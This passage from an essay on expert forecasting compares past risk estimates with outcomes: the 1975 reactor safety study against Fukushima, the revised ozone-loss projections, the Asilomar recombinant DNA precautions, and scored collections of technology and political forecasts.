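It had studied reactors very similar to those at Fukushima Daiichi, which belong to the same General Electric family as Peach Bottom's. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The diesel generators started, but a tsunami about 14 metres high, more than twice the height the plant was designed for, then flooded most of them. The cores of three reactors melted over the next few days.

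The 1975 study included the kind of accident that happened at Fukushima, in which a plant loses grid power and then its generators, as one of its main sequences. But the team misjudged how easily one event could cause both failures. The team called the risk from tidal waves negligible because designers had to allow for the largest waves they could expect, and Fukushima's designers underestimated those waves. The American plants in the study face smaller tsunamis, but the same reasoning would have been wrong in Japan.

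In later American studies, analysts gave outside events more weight. In a restudy finished in 1990 and reviewed for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by a committee of American and foreign specialists, analysts estimated that failures inside Peach Bottom would cause a meltdown about once in 220,000 reactor-years, and fires about once in 50,000. Their estimate for earthquakes was about once in 13,000 or once in 320,000, depending on which of two groups of earthquake specialists they relied on. These two estimates differed by a factor of 25 because the groups disagreed about the ground beneath the plant.

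### Counting the melts

From the IAEA (2026) list of the 417 reactors now operating and their ages, one can work out that they have run for about 14,000 reactor-years. Roughly 200 closed reactors add about 6,000, which makes about 20,000 in all. At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number so far is therefore one. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events happen independently at a steady rate. If the expected number is m, the chance of exactly k events is:

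mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

If the expected number of meltdowns is one (m = 1), the chance of none is 37%, of exactly one 37%, of two 18%, and of three or more 8%. The chance of five or more is about 0.4%.

Five reactors have melted down in three accidents, and three of those reactors were at Fukushima. The table shows how much the meltdown rate depends on whether one counts accidents or reactors. The reactor-years are rounded.

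| What one counts | Number | Reactor-years | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 22% |
| Accidents at pressurised and boiling water reactors worldwide | 2 | 16,000 | 0.8 | 19% |
| All three accidents | 3 | 20,000 | 1 | 8% |
| All reactors that melted | 5 | 20,000 | 1 | 0.4% |

The last row is misleading because the formula assumes that melts are independent, and a single wave caused three of them. The first two rows are closest to what the team studied, and they give only weak evidence that its estimate was too low. But the team expected newer reactors to be safer, and it warned against applying its figure to more than 100 reactors or for more than five to ten years. If it was right about newer reactors, fewer than one accident was expected, which makes three more surprising. The record is worse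 if we include early or experimental reactors in which a little fuel melted. Fermi 1 near Detroit, Chapelcross in Scotland, Lucens in Switzerland and two reactors at Saint-Laurent in France would double the count of melted reactors to ten.

Three accidents are too few to estimate the rate precisely. They are compatible with anything from about 1 in 24,000 reactor-years to 1 in 2,600, allowing a 5% chance of error at each end. The team's estimate is just inside the optimistic end of this range. If the industry's reviewers had been right that the estimate was 12 times too high, the expected number of meltdowns by now would be less than 0.1, and the chance of three accidents would be about 1 in 10,000.

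Published estimates of the observed accident rate differ mainly in which events are counted. In 1982 the Commission's contractors counted near misses as well as accidents. They screened 19,400 reports from American plants and found 52 significant events between 1969 and 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*. An event with a 1% chance of damaging the core counted as a hundredth of an accident, and Three Mile Island counted as one. This gave a rate of about one accident per 200 to 600 reactor-years, at least 30 times the 1975 estimate. The industry called this far too high, and the estimate did depend heavily on Three Mile Island, which happened when most plants were new.

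In 2012 Jos Lelieveld and two colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors as four separate events in 14,500 reactor-years, or about one every 3,600 reactor-years. They rounded this to one in 5,000, or a major accident somewhere in the world every 10 to 20 years. They did not distinguish between old and new designs. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette measured accidents by cost and found that those costing more than $20 million had become less common since the 1970s, particularly after Chernobyl, but that the worst had become far more expensive than the rest. They estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years.

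Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque rejected the assumption of independence and gave recent years more weight. In their model, the Fukushima accident raised the expected risk for the following year tenfold. That is a lot to infer from one tsunami, since it changed what people knew about the plants but not how dangerous they were.

Defenders of nuclear power reply that an average over 70 years is a poor guide to the risk at today's plants. American reactors have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. Operators have better training and control rooms, and since Fukushima many plants keep portable pumps and generators on hand. The 1975 study also made reactors safer. It identified a faulty arrangement of valves as a leading source of danger at plants like Surry, and the owners of those plants had dealt with it by 1978. So a good estimate of risk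 can go out of date because people act on it. The improvements are real, but there have been too few accidents to measure how much they have reduced the risk.

### Predicted and observed harm

Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to kill nobody. It estimated that only one in 170 would kill more than ten members of the public within a year, and one in 500 would kill more than 100. So far this has held up, since radiation killed no members of the public within a year in any of the three accidents. The explosion and radiation sickness at Chernobyl killed about 30 people, but they were plant workers and firefighters, whom the team's estimates did not cover.

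Later cancers are harder to compare because doctors cannot tell which ones the radiation caused. The worst case from Rasmussen's team was 1,500 cancer deaths a year for about 30 years, or 45,000 in all. The executive summary gave cancer deaths only as yearly rates, next to the much larger number of ordinary cancers. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the 600,000 people most exposed at Chernobyl, and another team later projected about 16,000 across Europe by 2065. Both figures come from models of how radiation dose affects cancer, much like the one Rasmussen's team used, so they don't independently test its prediction. For Fukushima, the United Nations committee on radiation expects no detectable increase in cancer.

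The evacuation of Fukushima did far more harm than the radiation. Japanese officials attribute more than 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the disruption that followed the disaster, and many of the dead were old or sick people who had to move. Rasmussen's team estimated seven kinds of harm, including the cost of moving people, but not deaths caused by moving them.

The team also badly underestimated the cost of an accident. Its worst case, which it gave a chance of one in a billion per reactor-year, was $14 billion of damage outside the plant, or roughly $80 billion in today's money. The Japanese government expects to spend about 15 trillion yen, more than $100 billion, on compensation and on cleaning up the land around Fukushima. The evacuation zone there covered about 440 square miles, compared with 290 in the team's worst case. The team's estimates were too low partly because three reactors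 melted down at one site, and it had considered only one at a time.

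## Ozone depletion and recombinant DNA: warnings that were revised

Rasmussen's estimate of the meltdown risk became partly outdated because plant owners fixed a fault his team had found. Two warnings published within a month of each other in the summer of 1974 led to much bigger changes. Chemists warned that the gases in spray cans could destroy part of the ozone layer, and molecular biologists warned that moving genes between organisms might create new diseases. Within ten years, experts in both fields thought the danger was much smaller than they had feared. The atmospheric chemists were mistaken, but as far as anyone can tell, the biologists were right about recombinant DNA.

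### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. A small amount of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. They react with almost nothing, which made them safe to use but also meant that nothing near the ground would remove them.

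Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases would go. CFCs slowly drift upwards until, above about 20 kilometres, strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone through a cycle of two reactions. The first destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom, which can then start the cycle again. If each atom goes through the cycle 10,000 times, a few parts per billion of chlorine can control the amount of ozone, even though ozone is present at several parts per million.

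Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. At the production rates of 1972, their concentration would eventually reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time. The damage would keep growing for some time after production stopped, because gas already released would still be rising through the atmosphere. Their 1974 paper gave no figure for the total loss of ozone, but according to *The Hole Story*, a sceptical 1992 article in Reason magazine, they predicted a decline of 7% to 13% over a century. They considered only reactions between gases and, in a caveat that later became important, wrote that "essentially nothing is known" about reactions of chlorine on solid particles in the stratosphere.

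### Four estimates in eight years

The US National Academy of Sciences set up panels to estimate how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it went on releasing CFCs at a constant rate. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gives the figures for 1976 and 1979, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered* gives the later ones.

| Year of report | Estimated eventual loss | Main reason for the change |
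|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5% | Chemists added chlorine nitrate to the models |
| 1979 | 16.5% | A reaction that makes hydroxyl (OH) proved much faster |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% | Reactions that remove OH proved faster |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% | Further corrections to the chemistry |

The estimates moved so much because most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in compounds that do not destroy ozone, and the models were very sensitive to how much of it was free. Rowland himself helped to lower the 1976 figure when he and others pointed out that chlorine monoxide (ClO) combines with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, one of these harmless compounds. In 1977 laboratory measurements showed that nitric oxide reacts with the hydroperoxyl radical (HO₂) many times faster than modellers had assumed. That reaction makes OH, which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, the other main store, so the estimate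 more than doubled.

Then chemists found that OH disappears faster than they had thought, mainly by reacting with nitric acid and a related compound, peroxynitric acid. Wofsy and Logan, in *Recent Developments in Stratospheric Photochemistry*, worked out the consequences for the 1982 report. At 20 kilometres, the new rates cut the modelled amount of OH to about a third and the amount of ClO to almost a tenth. ClO fell further because it depends on the square of OH, which both frees chlorine and reduces the nitric oxide that would otherwise break up ClO. Cutting OH to a third therefore cuts ClO to about a ninth.

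Scientists already had reason to doubt the 1979 estimate. Models of the time produced more than ten times as much ClO below 25 kilometres as balloon instruments measured, and in 1978 two researchers had pointed out that less OH would remove the discrepancy. With the new rates, models and measurements agreed fairly well below 30 kilometres.

Even so, the specialists did not think the question was settled. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, another paper for the 1982 report, Cicerone wrote that it would not be surprising if the estimates continued "to oscillate", and that they could rise or fall. Forecasters should view their next revision the same way. Cicerone had no serious doubt that chlorine would strongly attack ozone at 40 kilometres, but was uncertain about the lower stratosphere, where ozone might even increase enough to make up for the loss.

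Outsiders were more impressed by the falling numbers. A 1982 Academy report predicted 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for every 1% of ozone lost, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). At that rate, cutting the forecast from 16.5% to 3% lowered the expected number of additional cases from 200,000–500,000 to under 100,000. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, when the estimates were rising. In March 1984 The Christian Science Monitor wrote that the Academy had twice reduced "an alarming forecast". CFC makers argued that governments should wait for convincing measurements and could do so without significant risk. But such measurements were hard to make. Cicerone noted that exhaust from ordinary jet aircraft might have added enough ozone at lower altitudes to hide a 1.5% loss higher up.

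### The hole that no model predicted

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40%. The loss was so unexpected that they had first suspected their instrument and delayed publication. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors. NASA's scientists reexamined the data and found that the hole was about the size of the continental United States.

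The models missed the Antarctic ozone hole because they left out the reactions on solid particles that Molina and Rowland had set aside in 1974. In the dark Antarctic winter, the stratosphere falls below about −78°C, cold enough for thin clouds to form. On the surface of the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride reacts with chlorine nitrate and releases chlorine gas. Nitric acid stays in the particles, so little nitrogen dioxide is left to bind the chlorine again. *A Hole in the Sky* explains that the destruction begins when the sun returns. Sunlight splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and ClO becomes so concentrated that its molecules react with one another. This second cycle does not need the free oxygen atoms that the ordinary cycle depends on, which are scarce at that height.

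The Academy lowered its estimate in 1976 partly because chlorine nitrate seemed to store chlorine safely. Over Antarctica, chlorine nitrate was one of the main sources of the chlorine that destroyed the ozone. The modellers had in effect given the reactions on polar clouds a probability of zero, as reactor analysts do with accident paths they have not thought of. Better agreement with measurements at middle latitudes could not reveal the mistake, since the clouds form mainly near the poles. The Academy's range for ozone loss had narrowed from 5–9% to 2–4% just before the discovery of the hole.

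In September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production by the end of the century. That month NASA flew instruments into the hole and found that ozone dropped sharply where chlorine monoxide rose. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries had almost entirely stopped making CFCs by 1996. The total amount of ozone-destroying gas in the lower atmosphere peaked between 1992 and 1994 and has been falling slowly since.

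Rowland (1996), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)*, expected large Antarctic ozone losses until the middle of the 21st century. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

The 1984 panel's estimate of long-run ozone loss assumed constant emissions, but emissions grew. GDRC's *The MEA Repository*, an online collection on environmental treaties, gives measured losses since 1979 of about 3% to 5% at middle latitudes, more than 60% in the Antarctic spring, and none in the tropics. So within about two decades the world had lost roughly as much ozone as the panel expected it to lose in the long run. Late in 1984 three Harvard scientists, Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy, calculated that if emissions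 grew by 3% a year, the loss could exceed 15% by the middle of the next century. Their model also left out polar clouds. In the model, ozone loss sped up once there was more chlorine than nitrogen oxides could hold.

### Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. After he lectured on this at a summer school in Sicily, about eighty people argued about the dangers until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. Berg put off placing the new DNA in bacteria.

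In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international meeting could assess them. *Trust in Science* recounts that they were especially worried about genes for antibiotic resistance, genes for bacterial toxins, and DNA from viruses that cause cancer. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might infect laboratory staff and spread. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* adds that many of the researchers were biochemists with less experience than microbiologists in handling dangerous microbes. The public debate was often about other matters, such as the hopes of curing disease and fears of "armies of obedient slaves" in a 1975 New York Times article quoted in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*.

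Not all scientists welcomed the caution. At a 1973 meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale had argued that people trying to control cancer should accept some risk, even if five or ten of them died. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports his complaint that safety precautions would use up grant money and delay the work.

About 140 people, mostly biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They agreed that researchers should design each experiment with containment that matched its estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice at the bench to sealed laboratories. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, such as a strain of *E. coli* that needed a chemical it could not get in the gut. The participants also agreed not to do the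 most dangerous experiments for the time being. They did not put probabilities on any of the hazards. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* notes that the participants expected their risk estimates to be intuitive at first, and planned to change the containment levels as they learned more.

The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within three years. By then specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which had been grown in test tubes for decades, could not easily become an epidemic germ. Biologists had also discovered that animal genes are usually interrupted by stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot edit out, so a bacterium would rarely make a working animal protein by accident. Government researchers tested one of the original fears by putting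 the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s most gene-splicing experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care.

Nobody has traced an epidemic or a new disease to recombinant DNA research in the fifty years since. Laboratory workers have accidentally infected themselves with engineered viruses, but these were mostly viruses that could already infect people. Gene therapy, in which doctors deliberately give patients engineered viruses, has done more harm. One of these viruses killed a patient in a 1999 trial, and others later caused leukaemia in several children.

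Some scientists concluded that the alarm had been a mistake. They argued that the moratorium delayed useful research, especially on cancer viruses, and frightened the public about a danger that did not exist. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter and soon regretted it. Others argue that the precautions worked, because they kept the riskiest experiments out of ordinary laboratories while researchers found out which ones were safe.

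The relaxation of the recombinant DNA rules helps show whether containment had prevented outbreaks or the fears had been exaggerated. Thousands of laboratories gave up most of their containment and no outbreak followed, so the fears about routine gene splicing were exaggerated. The more experiments there have been without an outbreak, the lower the risk is likely to be. If a million similar experiments cause no outbreak, the chance per experiment is probably below three in a million, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. This is weak evidence about work with dangerous germs, for which laboratories still use strict containment. It also doesn't show that the moratorium was foolish in 1974, when nobody had done the experiments that later reassured people.

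### Warnings that change the outcome

A forecast of what will happen if nobody acts cannot be checked against the outcome once people act. The Academy's panels estimated how much ozone would be lost if the world kept releasing CFCs. The world stopped releasing them, so today's ozone layer cannot show whether the 1979 estimate of 16.5% was right.

A good outcome can be weak evidence that a technology was safe if people took precautions. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster is 90% likely without precautions and 10% likely with them. If it is safe, there will be no disaster. If no disaster occurs without precautions, the chance that the technology was dangerous falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. If none occurs with precautions, the chance falls only to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%.

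The same reasoning gives anyone whose prediction failed an easy excuse, so it should carry weight only when there is other evidence that the danger was real. There is plenty of such evidence for ozone. The hole appeared while CFC emissions were still high, aircraft measurements showed chlorine destroying ozone, and the atmosphere's chlorine began to fall after the treaty. In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues also modelled an atmosphere in which CFC production had kept growing by 3% a year. It lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and about two-thirds by 2065. Nobody can check this estimate directly, but the model includes polar clouds, which the 1984 models left out.

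## Large collections of technology forecasts and their scores

The cases of trade, nuclear power, ozone and gene splicing are a small, non-random sample. People remember them partly because the experts had to change their minds. To learn how accurate experts usually are, researchers have to collect many forecasts, whether or not they came true, and score them all by the same rule.

### Experts who said it could not be done

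The philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) and Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) warn readers not to rely on experts who declare a technology impossible or far off, and both use the same examples. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", and by Ord's account Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and in December 1942 he ran the first reactor. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903.

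Each story is weaker than it sounds. Rutherford's remark annoyed Szilard into working on the problem, so the timing was no coincidence. Ord also acknowledges in a footnote that the date is uncertain and that Rutherford may have been deliberately playing down a danger. When a colleague asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said about 10%, so he may have been well calibrated, though one forecast cannot settle it. The evidence for Wright's remark is a 1908 speech in which he recalled saying it in private.

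The bigger problem is how the examples were chosen. Suppose leading scientists have called 10,000 things impossible or remote. A writer looking for embarrassing quotations would have 100 to choose from if the scientists were wrong 1% of the time, and 9,900 if they were wrong 99% of the time. Finding three is easy either way, so it is almost no evidence of how often the scientists were wrong.

Defenders of the examples reply that flight and nuclear energy belong on almost any list of the hundred most important inventions, so at least 2% of such inventions took nearly everyone by surprise. They add that a listener who hears "remote possibility" and doesn't ask for a number is misled, whatever Fermi meant. Both replies are fair, but the examples show only that experts' confident denials can be wrong, not how often they are.

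### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and the leading futurist of his day, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*. It lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future* (2002), Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", which meant a good prediction that had come true.

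About 45 of the 100 passed. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because in 1967 its costs were already falling steadily and its capabilities rising. The economist John Kay drew a similar lesson from the same book in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998). He writes that someone who had projected the historical pace of progress from 1966 would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

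Kahn and Wiener said they would probably accept 90% to 95% of the predictions, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that they expected nine in ten to come true. After the 100 innovations, they listed 25 "less likely" ones on which they would have accepted even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83%, so they must have given everything on the main list a higher probability than that. If so, they were very overconfident. Some of the forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were too vague for the judges to agree on. It is also hard to say how difficult the list was, because nobody had asked other informed people in 1967 what they expected.

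### How the scoring rule changes the answer

Researchers have scored several other collections. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored forecasts that gave a date. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used forecasts from 1990s writing about war in 2020, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (2017) followed up on the breakthroughs that *MIT Technology Review* had picked. In 2011, Rick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente reviewed forecasts about mental health care made in 1981.

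| Forecasts | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 | Judges' average rating at least "Okay" | 45% |
| Dated technology forecasts | 1 to 10 | Happened close to the stated year | 38% to 39% |
| Dated technology forecasts | 11 or more | Happened close to the stated year | 14% |
| 81 forecasts of military technology | 20 to 30 | A tested system existed by the deadline | 76% |
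| 40 breakthroughs picked by a magazine | 10 to 15 | Sales above $10 billion | 10% |
| 18 forecasts about mental health care | 30 | Happened, or did not, as forecast | 72% |

Differences in scoring explain most of why forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead do far better in the table's last column than forecasts 11 years ahead. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right if it missed the predicted date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. Suppose a writer in 1996 predicted a certain kind of drone by 2020, and it went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count this as right, because the drone existed by the deadline. Under the 30% rule the forecast would be wrong, because the drone would have had to appear between about 2013 and 2027. The magazine's picks had to succeed commercially, and an invention can work perfectly but sell badly.

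The 76% is generous for other reasons. Kott and Perconti threw out forecasts that were too vague to judge, then had ten senior Army scientists score the rest from 0 to 1, with partial credit. They published the scores in 2018, two years before the forecasts' deadline. Their list includes both a forecast that aircraft would carry electromagnetic guns and a forecast that they would not, so one of the two was bound to be right. They did not count important military technologies that appeared but that none of the five sources had predicted, which they call perhaps the most serious limitation. On the other hand, they deleted the original caveats, such as "if sufficient progress is made", which made some forecasts bolder than their writers intended.

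The mental health forecasters predicted that nine of the 18 developments would happen and nine would not, and they were right about 13. As a baseline, someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters did better than luck, though not by a wide margin.

Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies, because the scoring rule stays the same. Among the military forecasts that Kott and Perconti scored, those about sensors averaged 95%, those about cyber and electronic warfare 94%, and those about weapons fired at visible targets 50%. Forecasts about information technology averaged 87% overall, against 65% for those about physical effects. Kott and Perconti calculate that luck alone would produce a gap like this between 0.4% and 3.5% of the time, depending on how one treats half-right forecasts. Fye and colleagues also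 found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain why from their data.

Of the nine features that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. A related report that one of the team wrote for the US Defense Department in 2012 found that people who extrapolated measured trends predicted dates better than people who relied on expert opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Wrong dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

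### The cost of solar, wind and batteries

The best comparison of expert forecasts with trend-based ones comes from energy. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took the probability ranges specialists had given for the future costs of energy technologies and, for six of the technologies, compared them with actual costs in 2019. They also calculated what simple models would have predicted for 2019 using only the data available in earlier years.

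The models use two rules. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (total units made)⁻ᵇ

If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so a $100 item will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, however many units anyone makes. The two rules give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate. For example, *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, a paper about electric trucks, reports that battery packs have become 28% cheaper with each doubling and that production has grown by 60% a year. At that rate production doubles about every year and a half, so the cost falls by about 20% a year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law forecast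 best, with Moore's law close behind.

Meng and colleagues used four versions of these models and gave each forecast as a 90% range. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle forecasts were also closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. But for five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts from both the models and the experts were higher than the actual cost.

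The researchers warn against concluding that models always beat experts. They had only six technologies, all in energy and all affected by the same policies and markets, and no forecast looked more than ten years ahead. Some of the experts' ranges contained the outcome. The experts also had a harder task in one respect, because they gave their answers before 2019 and the researchers ran the models afterwards. The models used no later data, but by then Nagy and colleagues had shown which rules tend to work. A technology has a long record of falling costs only if people kept buying it, so the rules have had little testing on technologies that failed.

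Climate-policy modellers greatly underestimated how fast solar power would become cheaper. Their 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 had costs falling by an average of 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year. Over the decade, that is a fall of 80%, against an average projection of 23%. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* suggests that modellers used old data, left out learning curves, and assumed minimum costs and limits on how much solar could be installed. Experts' forecasts for electric trucks pointed to battery prices of about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050, but the market reached that price in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

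Extrapolating past trends would have predicted wind power costs no better than experts did. In a 2015 survey, the median expert expected wind power to become 24% to 30% cheaper by 2030, depending on the type. By 2019, onshore wind was already 28% to 36% cheaper than in 2014, and offshore wind 28% to 49% cheaper. *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), by Berkeley Lab, the US laboratory that led the survey, reports that costs fell below even the estimates that experts had given only a one-in-ten chance of being too high. Onshore costs had historically fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of capacity, but from 2014 to 2019 they fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. Offshore costs had been rising, so a trend model would probably have predicted further rises.

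The experts who gave wider ranges and lower costs in 2015 made better forecasts. When the researchers repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts, the expected cost of wind power in 2050 was about half what it had been five years before, partly because the cost in the starting year had fallen so far. Soon afterwards, forecasts started to come in too low instead of too high. Clean Air Task Force (2023) blames rigid reliance on particular cost forecasts for failed auctions and cancelled offshore projects in Britain and the United States, and advises planners to prepare for costs that fall only a little or rise moderately.

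Forecasts based on trends in consumption have also failed badly. In 2002 Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey reviewed forecasts from 1950 to 1980 of how much energy the United States would consume in 2000. Most were too high, and the forecasters were much too sure of them. They had not foreseen how much more efficiently Americans would use energy in response to the oil shocks of the 1970s. Nuclear planners made the same mistake with electricity demand. Energy use depends on prices and the decisions of millions of people, and its trend can change within a few years. The steady falls in cost that fit Wright's law come mostly from products that factories make in huge numbers, such as solar cells. Meng and colleagues found that for 2030 the models predicted lower costs than the experts for this kind of technology, and higher costs for less modular technologies.

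### Political experts

The largest study of expert forecasting is about politics. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic affairs to estimate the probability of events such as a change of government or a rise in defence spending. He published the scores for their more than 80,000 estimates in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Most questions had three possible answers, so someone choosing at random would be right a third of the time. The experts did only slightly better than that, and worse than simple rules such as predicting that recent trends would continue. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time, which is better evidence for Ord's warning than his three examples of physicists and inventors. Experts who combined many ideas did better than those who explained everything by one big theory.

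Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting*, points out that Tetlock's 2005 book cannot show that experts are no better than chance beyond about five years, though writers often cite it as proof. Tetlock had asked for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but by 2005 hardly any ten-year forecasts had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected. Tetlock and his colleagues published some of the 25-year results in 2023. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time for borders than for nuclear weapons.

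Tetlock's results are a limited guide to technology. Elections swing back and forth, so nobody should expect to know who will win the one after next, whereas the cost of solar cells has fallen for decades. His questions were also unusually clear and had a fixed set of answers, and he promised the experts anonymity. A scientist who predicts a breakthrough to a newspaper isn't answering a clear question and has no assurance that anyone will check the prediction. Most questions in Tetlock's later tournament, which identified the superforecasters (who have since done poorly on AI), were about events one to six months away.

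### Why so few long-range forecasts can be scored

Muehlhauser had hoped to measure how well people predict things ten or more years ahead, because the charity he worked for makes grants based on such predictions. He paid the team behind the study of dated forecasts to do another on long-range forecasts alone. He concluded that there was little to learn from any of this work.

Vague wording is the most common obstacle to scoring old forecasts. In 1964 forecasters predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description decades earlier if wide access means thousands of people than if it means billions. Some precise forecasts are also hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the figures the researchers found disagreed, and one source counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters also rarely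 gave probabilities, so nobody can test their calibration. Few had much reason to be careful, because even in the most famous exercises nobody had planned to check the results.

Some of the precise forecasts in his collection were good. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the figure was about 370. A 1980 forecast put the world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. These quantities change slowly and for well-understood reasons, so a horizon of 20 or 30 years is not in itself a reason to dismiss a forecast. A long horizon is a much better reason to dismiss forecasts that depend on an invention nobody has made yet or on how people will behave.

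Forecasts about computers have a good record, but the successes came mostly where hardware was getting cheaper at a measurable rate and forecasters could say what people would do with cheap computing. Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he had no trend that led from faster machines to that result. So a forecast's field matters less than whether some measured quantity connects the present to the thing predicted.

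When such a quantity exists, a forecaster should start from its trend and use a wide range. Experts are still useful for explaining why the trend might break, although the wind specialists missed a break that had already begun. They can also help when a technology is too new to have a trend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 paper, describes a method in which specialists rate how complex a design is and how much builders must adapt it to each site. Researchers then use the record of older technologies with similar ratings to estimate how fast the cost will fall. In tests on solar power, onshore wind and a type of solar plant that uses mirrors, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs, which is better than experts usually do when they predict prices directly.

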